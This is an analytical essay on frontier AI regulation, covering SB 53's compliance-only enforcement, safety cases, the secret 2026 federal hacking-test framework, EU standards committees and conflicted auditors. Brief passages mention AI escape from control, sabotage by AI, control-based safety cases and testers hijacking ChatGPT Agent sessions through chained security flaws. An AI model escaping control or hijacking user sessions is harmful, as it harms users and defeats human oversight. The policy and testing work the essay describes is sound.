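SB 53 applies in full to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased models. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

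The Act leaves the developer to choose both the tests and the results that count as passing. When it releases a model, the developer publishes a summary of its assessments and their results. It also sends the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

The state attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that counts as large.

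The Act provides for no routine inspections, so the attorney general would probably learn of a breach from an incident, a contradiction between published documents, or an employee. Whistleblower protections therefore matter a great deal, because an employee who assesses risks may be the only person, apart from the managers who made the decision, who knows that the company skipped a test.

### Compliance and adequacy

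Officials can check a developer's compliance, meaning whether it did what its framework promised, without judging the framework's adequacy, meaning whether keeping the promise would make the model safe enough. A company could comply fully with a worthless framework by promising to ask its model ten questions about viruses, asking all ten and publishing the answers accurately.

SB 53 is almost entirely a compliance law. The attorney general can reject a framework that omits one of the ten required subjects, but has no express power to reject one that covers them badly. An indirect challenge may be possible. If a developer announced that its ten-question test had shown a model to be safe, the attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading, and a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable. The court would then be applying an outside standard, but only after the model's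 release and only to what the company had said about its test.

SB 1047 would also have had developers write their own safety protocols, but its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models would have let a court find a protocol inadequate even if the company had followed it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban. The final version follows California's approach but, unlike California's law, gives a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. The office might use that power to set minimum test requirements. A developer could then argue in court that the office had rewritten the statute, much as three cities argued when the European Commission loosened the NOx limit.

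The European Union's code of practice also starts from frameworks that developers write, though it asks for more detail.

### A biological threshold as an example

The version of Anthropic's scaling policy in force in May 2025 set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. Models beyond the threshold needed tighter security and stronger protection against misuse.

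One of the tests for Claude Opus 4, released that month, was a small trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others could also use a version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic had estimated that the additional risk would be acceptable if AI multiplied scores by 2.8 or less, and significant if it multiplied them by 5 or more. The internet group scored 25 percent on average and the Opus group 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high. That was under the lower limit, but the margins of error were wide. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

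Suppose a company's legally required framework contained the same threshold, trial and limits. The attorney general could sue if the company skipped the trial, reported a factor of 1.5 after measuring 2.5, or measured a factor of 6 and released the model without the promised safeguards. But the attorney general could not sue because 2.8 was too generous, the groups were too small, or a written plan is a poor substitute for laboratory work.

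The framework's wording would also determine whether a release after an ambiguous result breaks the company's own rules. If the framework said that any measured factor below 2.8 passes, the company could have released Opus 4 without the extra safeguards and still complied. If it said that the company must be able to rule out significant help, the same release might have been a breach. The second wording is more protective, but a company can dispute what "rule out" and "significant" mean. A number is easier to enforce, but the company chooses the number it expects to be judged by. Since a company can be penalized only over what it promised, a cautious lawyer also has a reason to advise promising less.

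A promise in a voluntary policy may not be enforceable. For SB 53, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that may go beyond the law or differ from it. If a commitment appears only in the scaling policy, Anthropic can probably break it without penalty, as long as the company doesn't mislead anyone about having done so.

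### Safety cases for frontier AI

Under SB 53, the state has to show that a developer broke its framework. A requirement for safety cases, like the UN's rule for automated vehicles, would shift the burden of proof to the developer, which would have to show that its product is safe enough before release. An ambiguous result like the one for Opus 4 would then count against release, unless the developer could show that its safeguards were sufficient either way.

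Academics, government researchers and developers all began working on safety cases for AI at about the same time. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument that a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being able to do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Later that year, researchers at GovAI and the British government's AI Security Institute published a template for arguing that a model is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks. The developer divides the danger into kinds of attack, chooses tasks to represent each, and infers from the model's failures at the tasks that it could not carry out the attacks.

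Anthropic published sketches of possible safety cases for more capable models in November 2024. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework requires a safety case before the release of models that reach certain capability levels. But a governance body inside Google decides whether the safety case is adequate, so the developer both writes and accepts it.

California's expert group recommended that developers be open about their safety cases, because this would reveal "how developers justify decisions around model safety" (quoted in the committee's September analysis). SB 53 doesn't mention safety cases. It requires developers to summarize their test results, but the summaries can leave out their argument that the model is safe.

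To reject a safety case, a regulator would first need the legal power to delay a release and a stated level of acceptable risk to judge the argument against. It would also need access to the model without its safeguards, records of the failed runs, and enough time to try attacks the developer had not. Suppose the developer argues that its model can't break into a hospital network because it failed 30 practice tasks. A reviewer with good tools might get the model to complete one of those tasks within a week, which would defeat the argument even without proof that a real attack would succeed.

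Few governments have many people who could evaluate developers' safety evidence. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. An understaffed regulator would tend to accept whatever it couldn't refute, which would in practice shift the burden of proof back to the state. A power to reject also needs limits. According to Rozenshtein in Lawfare, Dario Amodei argued in June 2026 that the US government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

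### The federal testing framework of 2026

The federal government took almost the opposite approach from California's and wrote the test itself. In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

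Developers had more say over how the process would work. The order told the agencies to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under the framework, a company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

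The White House said in early August that the framework was complete but would not say what it contained. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies joined Anthropic and OpenAI at a meeting on 4 August to review the framework. Companies the White House had not invited learned little about the contents.

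Outsiders know about the framework only through people who attended or heard about the briefings. They told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, even though anyone can download them and developers can't recall them after finding a problem. Officials from several agencies conduct the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, so the review could miss incidents earlier in development.

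It is reasonable to keep the hacking tasks secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to fail them, and a published list might help criminals. But the threshold and most of the procedures are secret too, so if the NSA clears a model, outsiders can't tell whether the model was weak, the test was easy or the threshold was high. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

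Reviewers could also lack independence from the companies or from politicians. In May, before the order, Hatheway objected to letting the companies under review help design the process, and noted that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre described itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. An agency's scientists may find it harder to give an unwelcome result if the president's staff see it first.

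### Company practice first, law later

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the auditors' reports. The text reads, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

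The accord thus follows the same order as SB 53, in which companies settled on a practice and legislators later made it law. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have set January 2027 dates for standards on internal controls. If Congress later adopts the accord's four steps, it will probably start from whatever definition of adequate control the companies have agreed on by then.

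### Licensing without a published standard

In the summer of 2026, the government gave developers less choice than its documents suggested. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Anthropic worked with the government on the models' security before they returned. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, then released it widely in July after officials approved.

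Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare. In a longer piece for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that a company which has watched the government punish a rival can't freely refuse a request. Conner warns that an administration could secretly favour an ally or delay a critic's model. The Center for American Progress often opposes Trump, but the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reached a similar conclusion. It called the tests "a licensing system in disguise" and considered them worse than formal licensing because a company has almost no way to dispute a decision.

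These events came before the White House finished the framework, so they are weak evidence of how it works in practice, but they show that the government can delay a release and that developers will cooperate. Just Security argues that the courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system based on the order, because the order invokes no law that would allow one. That offers limited protection to a company facing export controls, which rest on a different legal authority.

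A formal licensing law would normally have to identify who decides, on what standard, and how a company can appeal. California has a public standard but can't use it to stop a release. The federal government has stopped releases without publishing the standard it applied. Developers influence both systems because they write the frameworks used in California and comment on the federal procedure. Outsiders can at least read and criticise the Californian documents.

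### Can a law keep up without sinking to the weakest practice?

The best argument for building on developers' frameworks is that tests go out of date quickly. Anthropic argued in 2025 that agreeing on standards could take months to years, while evaluation methods become outdated within months. If California had written a 2023 benchmark into law, that benchmark might well be saturated by now. A developer can update its framework as soon as it finds a better test.

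Companies had also tried out frameworks for two years before California required them. Legislators could therefore be fairly confident that a large developer could write one, follow it and publish results without giving away its secrets. But that experience is much weaker evidence that frameworks prevent harm, because a company that followed its framework and caused no catastrophe may have had a model that wasn't capable of causing one.

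These laws risk turning the weakest common practice into the legal minimum. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and it is hard to call a practice a consensus if one major company rejects it. If four of five developers tested their models with the safeguards removed and the fifth refused, a rule based on what all five accept would leave that test out. The other four would then be paying for a test that the law doesn't require and their competitor doesn't run.

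Competition could weaken safety practices further. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic warned that competing developers could face growing incentives to weaken their safety programmes, and gave this as a reason to support SB 53. Anthropic is right that the law prevents companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly", but they can still do so openly. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and nobody has to approve either.

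The minimum is still higher than before. A large developer that used to publish nothing now has to explain itself, and one that lies about its tests risks a penalty. The objection is stronger for later years, when models may be more dangerous and the companies' agreed practice may not have kept pace. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year from January 2027, but the Act requires recommendations only on which models and companies to cover. New York's new office has more room to raise the minimum through its rules. In California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) emphasises that frameworks must describe how the company has incorporated national and international standards. If someone wrote a demanding standard, it could therefore put pressure on weak frameworks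 without a new statute.

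## Who writes the detailed testing standards for AI

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to train them on sufficiently representative data and to check for bias. The Act doesn't specify how large a check must be or how big a difference between groups is acceptable. Technical standards fill these gaps, and people outside the legislature write them.

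### From a legal duty to a test

Suppose a standard required the developer to run equally strong applications from men and women through the software and compare the shares shortlisted from each group. If the software shortlists about 30 percent of applicants, a test with 100 applications per group has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so it would probably miss a real gap of 10 points. With 1,000 per group, the margin is 4 points and the test would almost certainly detect the gap. The legal duty is the same either way, but a developer with a biased product would much prefer the smaller test.

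In the EU, such a standard can have unusual legal force. The Commission asks a recognised standards organisation to write it, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this harmonised standard then gets a presumption of conformity, which, according to the European Commission, means it automatically counts as complying with the corresponding law. A company may prove compliance another way, but that is harder. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) points out that developers of most high-risk systems also carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The standard may therefore be the main outside constraint on how they test.

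Other documents guide AI testing with less legal force:

| Document | Who drafts it | Who decides | Who pays for participation | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standard | Experts in committee working groups | National standards bodies vote, then the Commission accepts or rejects | Experts or their employers, with EU grants for some groups | A full draft during a public enquiry, but no minutes or list of employers |
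| EU code of practice | Independent chairs | The chairs settle the text, then the Commission and member states assess it | Participants give their own time | Successive drafts and the final text |
| US government guidance | Agency staff | The agency | Taxpayers fund the staff, and anyone can comment free | Drafts and the final text |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Forum staff and companies' experts | The Forum | Member companies | The finished report |

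### The members of the European committee

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Danish standards body runs the committee's secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the two associations for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

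Experts draft the standards in working groups, and delegations from the national bodies vote on them. A company can join the national body in every country where it has a branch, if it pays the fees. Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers have a legal right to participate but no vote. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They advise on the law but do not vote or draft.

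CEN and CENELEC don't publish who employs the experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to JTC 21. It added people who were clearly identified as members in other posts or conference profiles, and found 143 members.

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
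| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| All others | 29 | 20% |

Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, although more than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies. The Commission responded to the claim that industry dominated the committee by citing the committee's own questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. Part of the disagreement may be over consultants, who could describe themselves as independent even if a technology company pays them.

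Neither count is conclusive. The Commission put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, Corporate Europe Observatory missed 57 people, and the share of members who worked for companies or consultancies could be anywhere from 39 percent (if none of the 57 did) to 68 percent (if all did). Outsiders can't check how many experts answered the questionnaire because the results are on a platform they can't access.

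Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that at most five people write the standards. Another expert had seen people from seven countries support the same position and later realised they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, though a delegation's leader must present the national committee's agreed position. Other organisations hold some important posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group on inclusiveness.

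Attending standards meetings takes money as well as time, because experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. The EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, but these grants cover all their work on standards, not only AI. The Commission says EU funding mostly offsets the costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory says it is often not enough. Large companies can afford to host or sponsor the meetings. Microsoft co-hosted a plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November.

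### The standard that the Commission rejected

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, the procedures and records they use to keep a product within the rules. An expert who worked on both the European and the international standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies pushed JTC 21, the European committee, to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for this purpose. A Microsoft employee edited both that standard and the committee's version.

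In ISO/IEC 42001, "risk" means risk to the organisation, whereas in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the company that sells the recruitment software expects a biased ranking to cost it €200,000 in complaints and a repair to cost €1 million, a manager who thinks only about risk to the company could reasonably leave the bias in place. But the Act is meant to protect the applicants whom the software wrongly rejects.

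The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and the experts agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The companies' push failed, but the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays because they prefer to work at the international level, where they face less opposition. That is possible, but a sincere disagreement over the definition of risk would also have taken time.

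Companies probably gain more from supplying the first draft than from winning votes. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. Company employees had edited six of the seven international texts with a named editor. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that work often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the starting point.

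### Late standards and closed meetings

The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025. When a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts that February, they found problems with the level of detail, the scope, and how the standards fitted together. A year later, the Official Journal still listed no standards for the AI Act. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, estimate that companies need at least 12 months to put the standards into practice. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI industry association, but companies, especially small ones, can hardly prepare to meet unfinished standards.

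In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its public enquiry could skip the final vote. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments, though the dates would be updated regularly. The Commission also proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for some and August 2028 for others. Faster drafting helps companies that are waiting for the rules, but short deadlines are harder to meet for a charity with one part-time expert than for a company with four full-time ones.

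If the finished standards are inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" to replace them. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime.

The public enquiry lets anyone in a member country comment on a complete draft. Outsiders can't follow the earlier stages, because CEN and CENELEC share working documents only within the bodies involved, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or employer without consent. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) nevertheless called transparency a key principle of the process.

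Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish committee minutes and the experts' employers, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that drafts have no legal effect and that releasing the preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also argued that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI developers from the committee and deprive it of their knowledge. That is a good reason not to ban developers, but the Commission could publish their names and employers without excluding anyone.

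In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. The Court had not decided whether the same applied to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she still wanted the Commission to press the standards organisations for more openness.

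### The code of practice for general-purpose models

JTC 21's standards for the AI Act cover high-risk uses such as recruitment. For general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, the Act lets developers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Signing the code is voluntary and doesn't give a presumption of conformity, but signatories can use the code to show how they comply.

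Independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. Model developers had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that developers would therefore do most of the work on the code. The chairs kept control of the text, but the workshops let developers explain their objections in more detail than anyone else could.

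The drafts changed in different directions on outside evaluation and on the list of risks:

| Draft | Outside evaluation | Risks that every signatory must assess |
|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Independent expert assessment where appropriate | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
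| Third, March 2025 | Outside risk assessment before release, unless the model is safe enough by stated criteria | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; manipulation |
| Final, July 2025 | Outside model evaluations, unless the model is as safe as a comparable one or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator | The same four |

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, objected that the third draft still required outside assessments. The final text kept that requirement only for evaluations of the model. An outsider who evaluates only the model may never examine the developer's wider argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The narrower requirement looks like a partial concession, though the drafts don't show whether the chairs made it because of CCIA Europe's objection or because qualified evaluators were scarce.

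The shorter list of risks matters to people who worry more about discrimination than about weapons. Signatories must still consider other serious risks, including to fundamental rights, but each developer first judges whether its own models create them. Developers didn't get everything they wanted from the code. Meta refused to sign it, arguing that it went far beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

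The Act allows the Commission to give the code more legal weight by granting it general validity throughout the EU. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry that covers, among other things, how the Commission is deciding whether to do so (Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026)).

### The US testing centre

In the United States, the main public body for AI testing standards is a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Abdu and Jacobs recount that in June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and called it "pro-innovation, pro-science". In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

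OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, so the institute had a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tested. Such access can still lead to useful criticism. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. By combining them with another attack, the testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

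The centre's staff have also drafted public guidance. Drafts from July 2024 and January 2025 cover how developers can anticipate, measure and manage the risk that someone will misuse a model, for example to develop weapons. A draft from January 2026 covers automated benchmark tests, including how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. These documents are voluntary and do not set a passing result. Anyone can comment on them, including developers.

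Politicians have influenced government work on AI standards in other ways. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. When the centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September, it measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives as well as how easily attackers could hijack them. An elected government may legitimately decide which harms its agencies should study, but it would be much worse for officials to change the findings.

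*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, based its account of the centre's informal reporting line to the White House on two former officials who spoke anonymously. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months before.

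The centre was already weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Others feared that the White House might alter or tone down its findings to please the industry.

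That fear combines political influence with developer influence, which need different evidence. It would be developer influence if the centre withheld a bad result because a company asked it to, but political influence if a White House official ordered this to avoid embarrassing the president, even if the company benefited. The government's interests often differ from developers'. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. So far, public evidence shows a change in who supervises the staff, but not that anyone has changed a test result.

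Congress could define the centre's role more clearly. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a Californian bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a draft federal law that would require a centre named CAISI to evaluate AI systems, develop voluntary standards and license auditors.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers also write testing guidance together, without government involvement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes reports on topics such as how to assess dangerous capabilities, set thresholds and use outside assessors. Because its members test the most capable models, it can compare methods that outsiders have never seen. The public sees the conclusions but not the arguments behind them, so readers can't tell whether a report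 omits a test because the test is useless or because one member refused to run it.

These reports are not standards in the usual sense. Abdu and Jacobs use NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and typically approved by a recognised professional organisation. The Forum has the experts and its members can reach agreement, but it represents only the companies that would have to pass the tests.

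Regulators may come to rely on the reports anyway, because some official texts measure a developer against its peers. California's SB 53 refers to industry consensus, and a report backed by most of the largest developers is obvious evidence of that consensus, even though the law doesn't name the Forum. The EU code defines best practice by what the developers of the most capable models accept as best. It also expects signatories to go beyond best practice in places, which gives the Commission some room to reject a weak industry norm.

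### Should a small commission write the standards?

The July 2026 version of California's SB 813 provided for a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits. Two members would come from AI businesses, one large and one small. Three others would be an academic, a civil society representative and a worker representative. The attorney general and the president of the state accountancy board would fill the last two seats or choose people to serve in their place.

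The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. It argued that no seven people could have the expertise to judge testing methods for health care, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. Established standards organisations, by contrast, bring together thousands of specialists in separate committees over many years. The Chamber is right about the range of knowledge required, since someone who can design a good test of recruitment software may know nothing about AI that controls a power station.

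The bill required the commission to evaluate existing standards and set up working groups, so its seven members would not have had to write everything themselves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that the working groups could draft individual standards for the full commission to consider. A large organisation doesn't guarantee broad authorship if only five people in a national committee do the writing. Taking many years to write a standard is also a serious drawback when the models change every few months. By February 2026, JTC 21 had existed for more than four years and had not yet produced a standard that gave a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

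The Chamber also complained that the bill didn't make clear whether the commission would have to invite public comment or whether courts could review its standards. Those are reasonable demands, but they apply equally to a private standards organisation whose text a government later adopts.

Expertise also cannot settle every part of a standard. Specialists can work out how many applications the recruitment test needs, but not whether a gap of three points between men and women is acceptable. IEEE 2846, a standard for automated vehicles, leaves such values to developers or regulators. Developers will set them if no public body does.

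## Who audits AI developers, and who chooses and pays the auditor

New laws and bills in the United States have private auditors apply testing standards to individual AI developers and report the results. In most of them, the developer hires its own auditor, as carmakers hire the companies that witness their emissions tests. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from factories in India.

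### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old rules.

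Under the reform, each plant was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements showed that the true share was 59 percent, so at least 52 of every 100 plants had a false pass. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the reform, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. The plants cut their pollution in response by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly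 under the new one, so the improvement probably came from better incentives, not better auditors.

The experiment can't show which change did the most, because every plant in the reformed group had the whole package. Only the accuracy bonus started later, and by then the auditors had also learned that the re-checks were real. A simple calculation suggests that the changes reinforce each other. Lying pays an auditor if

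g > p × L

where g is the value of the contract that an honest report would lose, p is the chance that a re-check exposes the lie, and L is what the auditor then forfeits. If the contract is worth $2 million and re-checks expose one lie in five, the penalty has to exceed $10 million before honesty pays better. Random assignment makes g small, because the client can neither rehire nor dismiss the auditor. Re-checks raise p, and an accuracy bonus raises L. If random assignment cut g to $100,000, a penalty of just over $500,000 would be enough.

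A law that includes only one of these changes may therefore achieve much less than the Gujarat reform did. Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close, which gave factories a reason to care about an honest report.

### The rules for AI auditors

Illinois's legislature passed SB 315, a bill on the largest AI developers, in May 2026. Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it, and an Illinois bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it within 60 days. By October, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) listed it alongside the laws of California and New York.

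California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. SB 813 creates independent verification organizations (IVOs), auditors that meet state requirements for assessing AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. In July, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which would have the Commerce Department license IVOs nationally.

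Anthropic has made two proposals of its own. In June it published the Advanced AI Framework, a list of policies for governments (Anthropic, 2026). In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress.

| Rule | Who qualifies auditors | Who selects | Who pays | Is adequacy judged? | Who sets the method | What the regulator may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
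| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody licenses them | Developer | Developer | No, only compliance and internal controls | Auditor, following accepted auditing standards | Read the audit reports |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State sets requirements for IVOs and keeps a register | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Developer | Yes, IVOs assess safety risks | IVO, using credible methods | Set requirements for IVOs, but not compel an assessment |
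| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Nobody licenses them, but they must be competent | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | No | Auditor, following accepted practice | Read the report; the attorney general can seek fines |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Commerce Department | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Yes | IVO proposes, department approves | Order extra assessments, revoke licences, suspend a model in an emergency |
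| Anthropic's June framework | Perhaps an agency, by licensing or rating | Developer, or an agency at random | Developer, government or a common fund | Yes | Evaluator, perhaps under published standards | Options include fines and bans on new releases |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators certify themselves | Developer | Developer, as critics read it | Yes | Evaluator | Ask a court to block a model |

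Both state schemes and the federal bill leave the choice of auditor to the developer. Only Anthropic's framework raises the possibility of assigning auditors at random.

### Compliance audits in Illinois

SB 315 largely copies California's SB 53, which requires large developers to write and follow a safety framework, but adds a yearly audit. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, any material departures and the reasons for them, and how well its internal controls work, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. The report must also list the audit's staff, methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

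Illinois's audit requirement closes one gap in California's law, which provides for no routine inspections. In Illinois, an auditor with access to the company's records must check that the developer ran the tests it promised, but does not have to consider whether those tests were any good.

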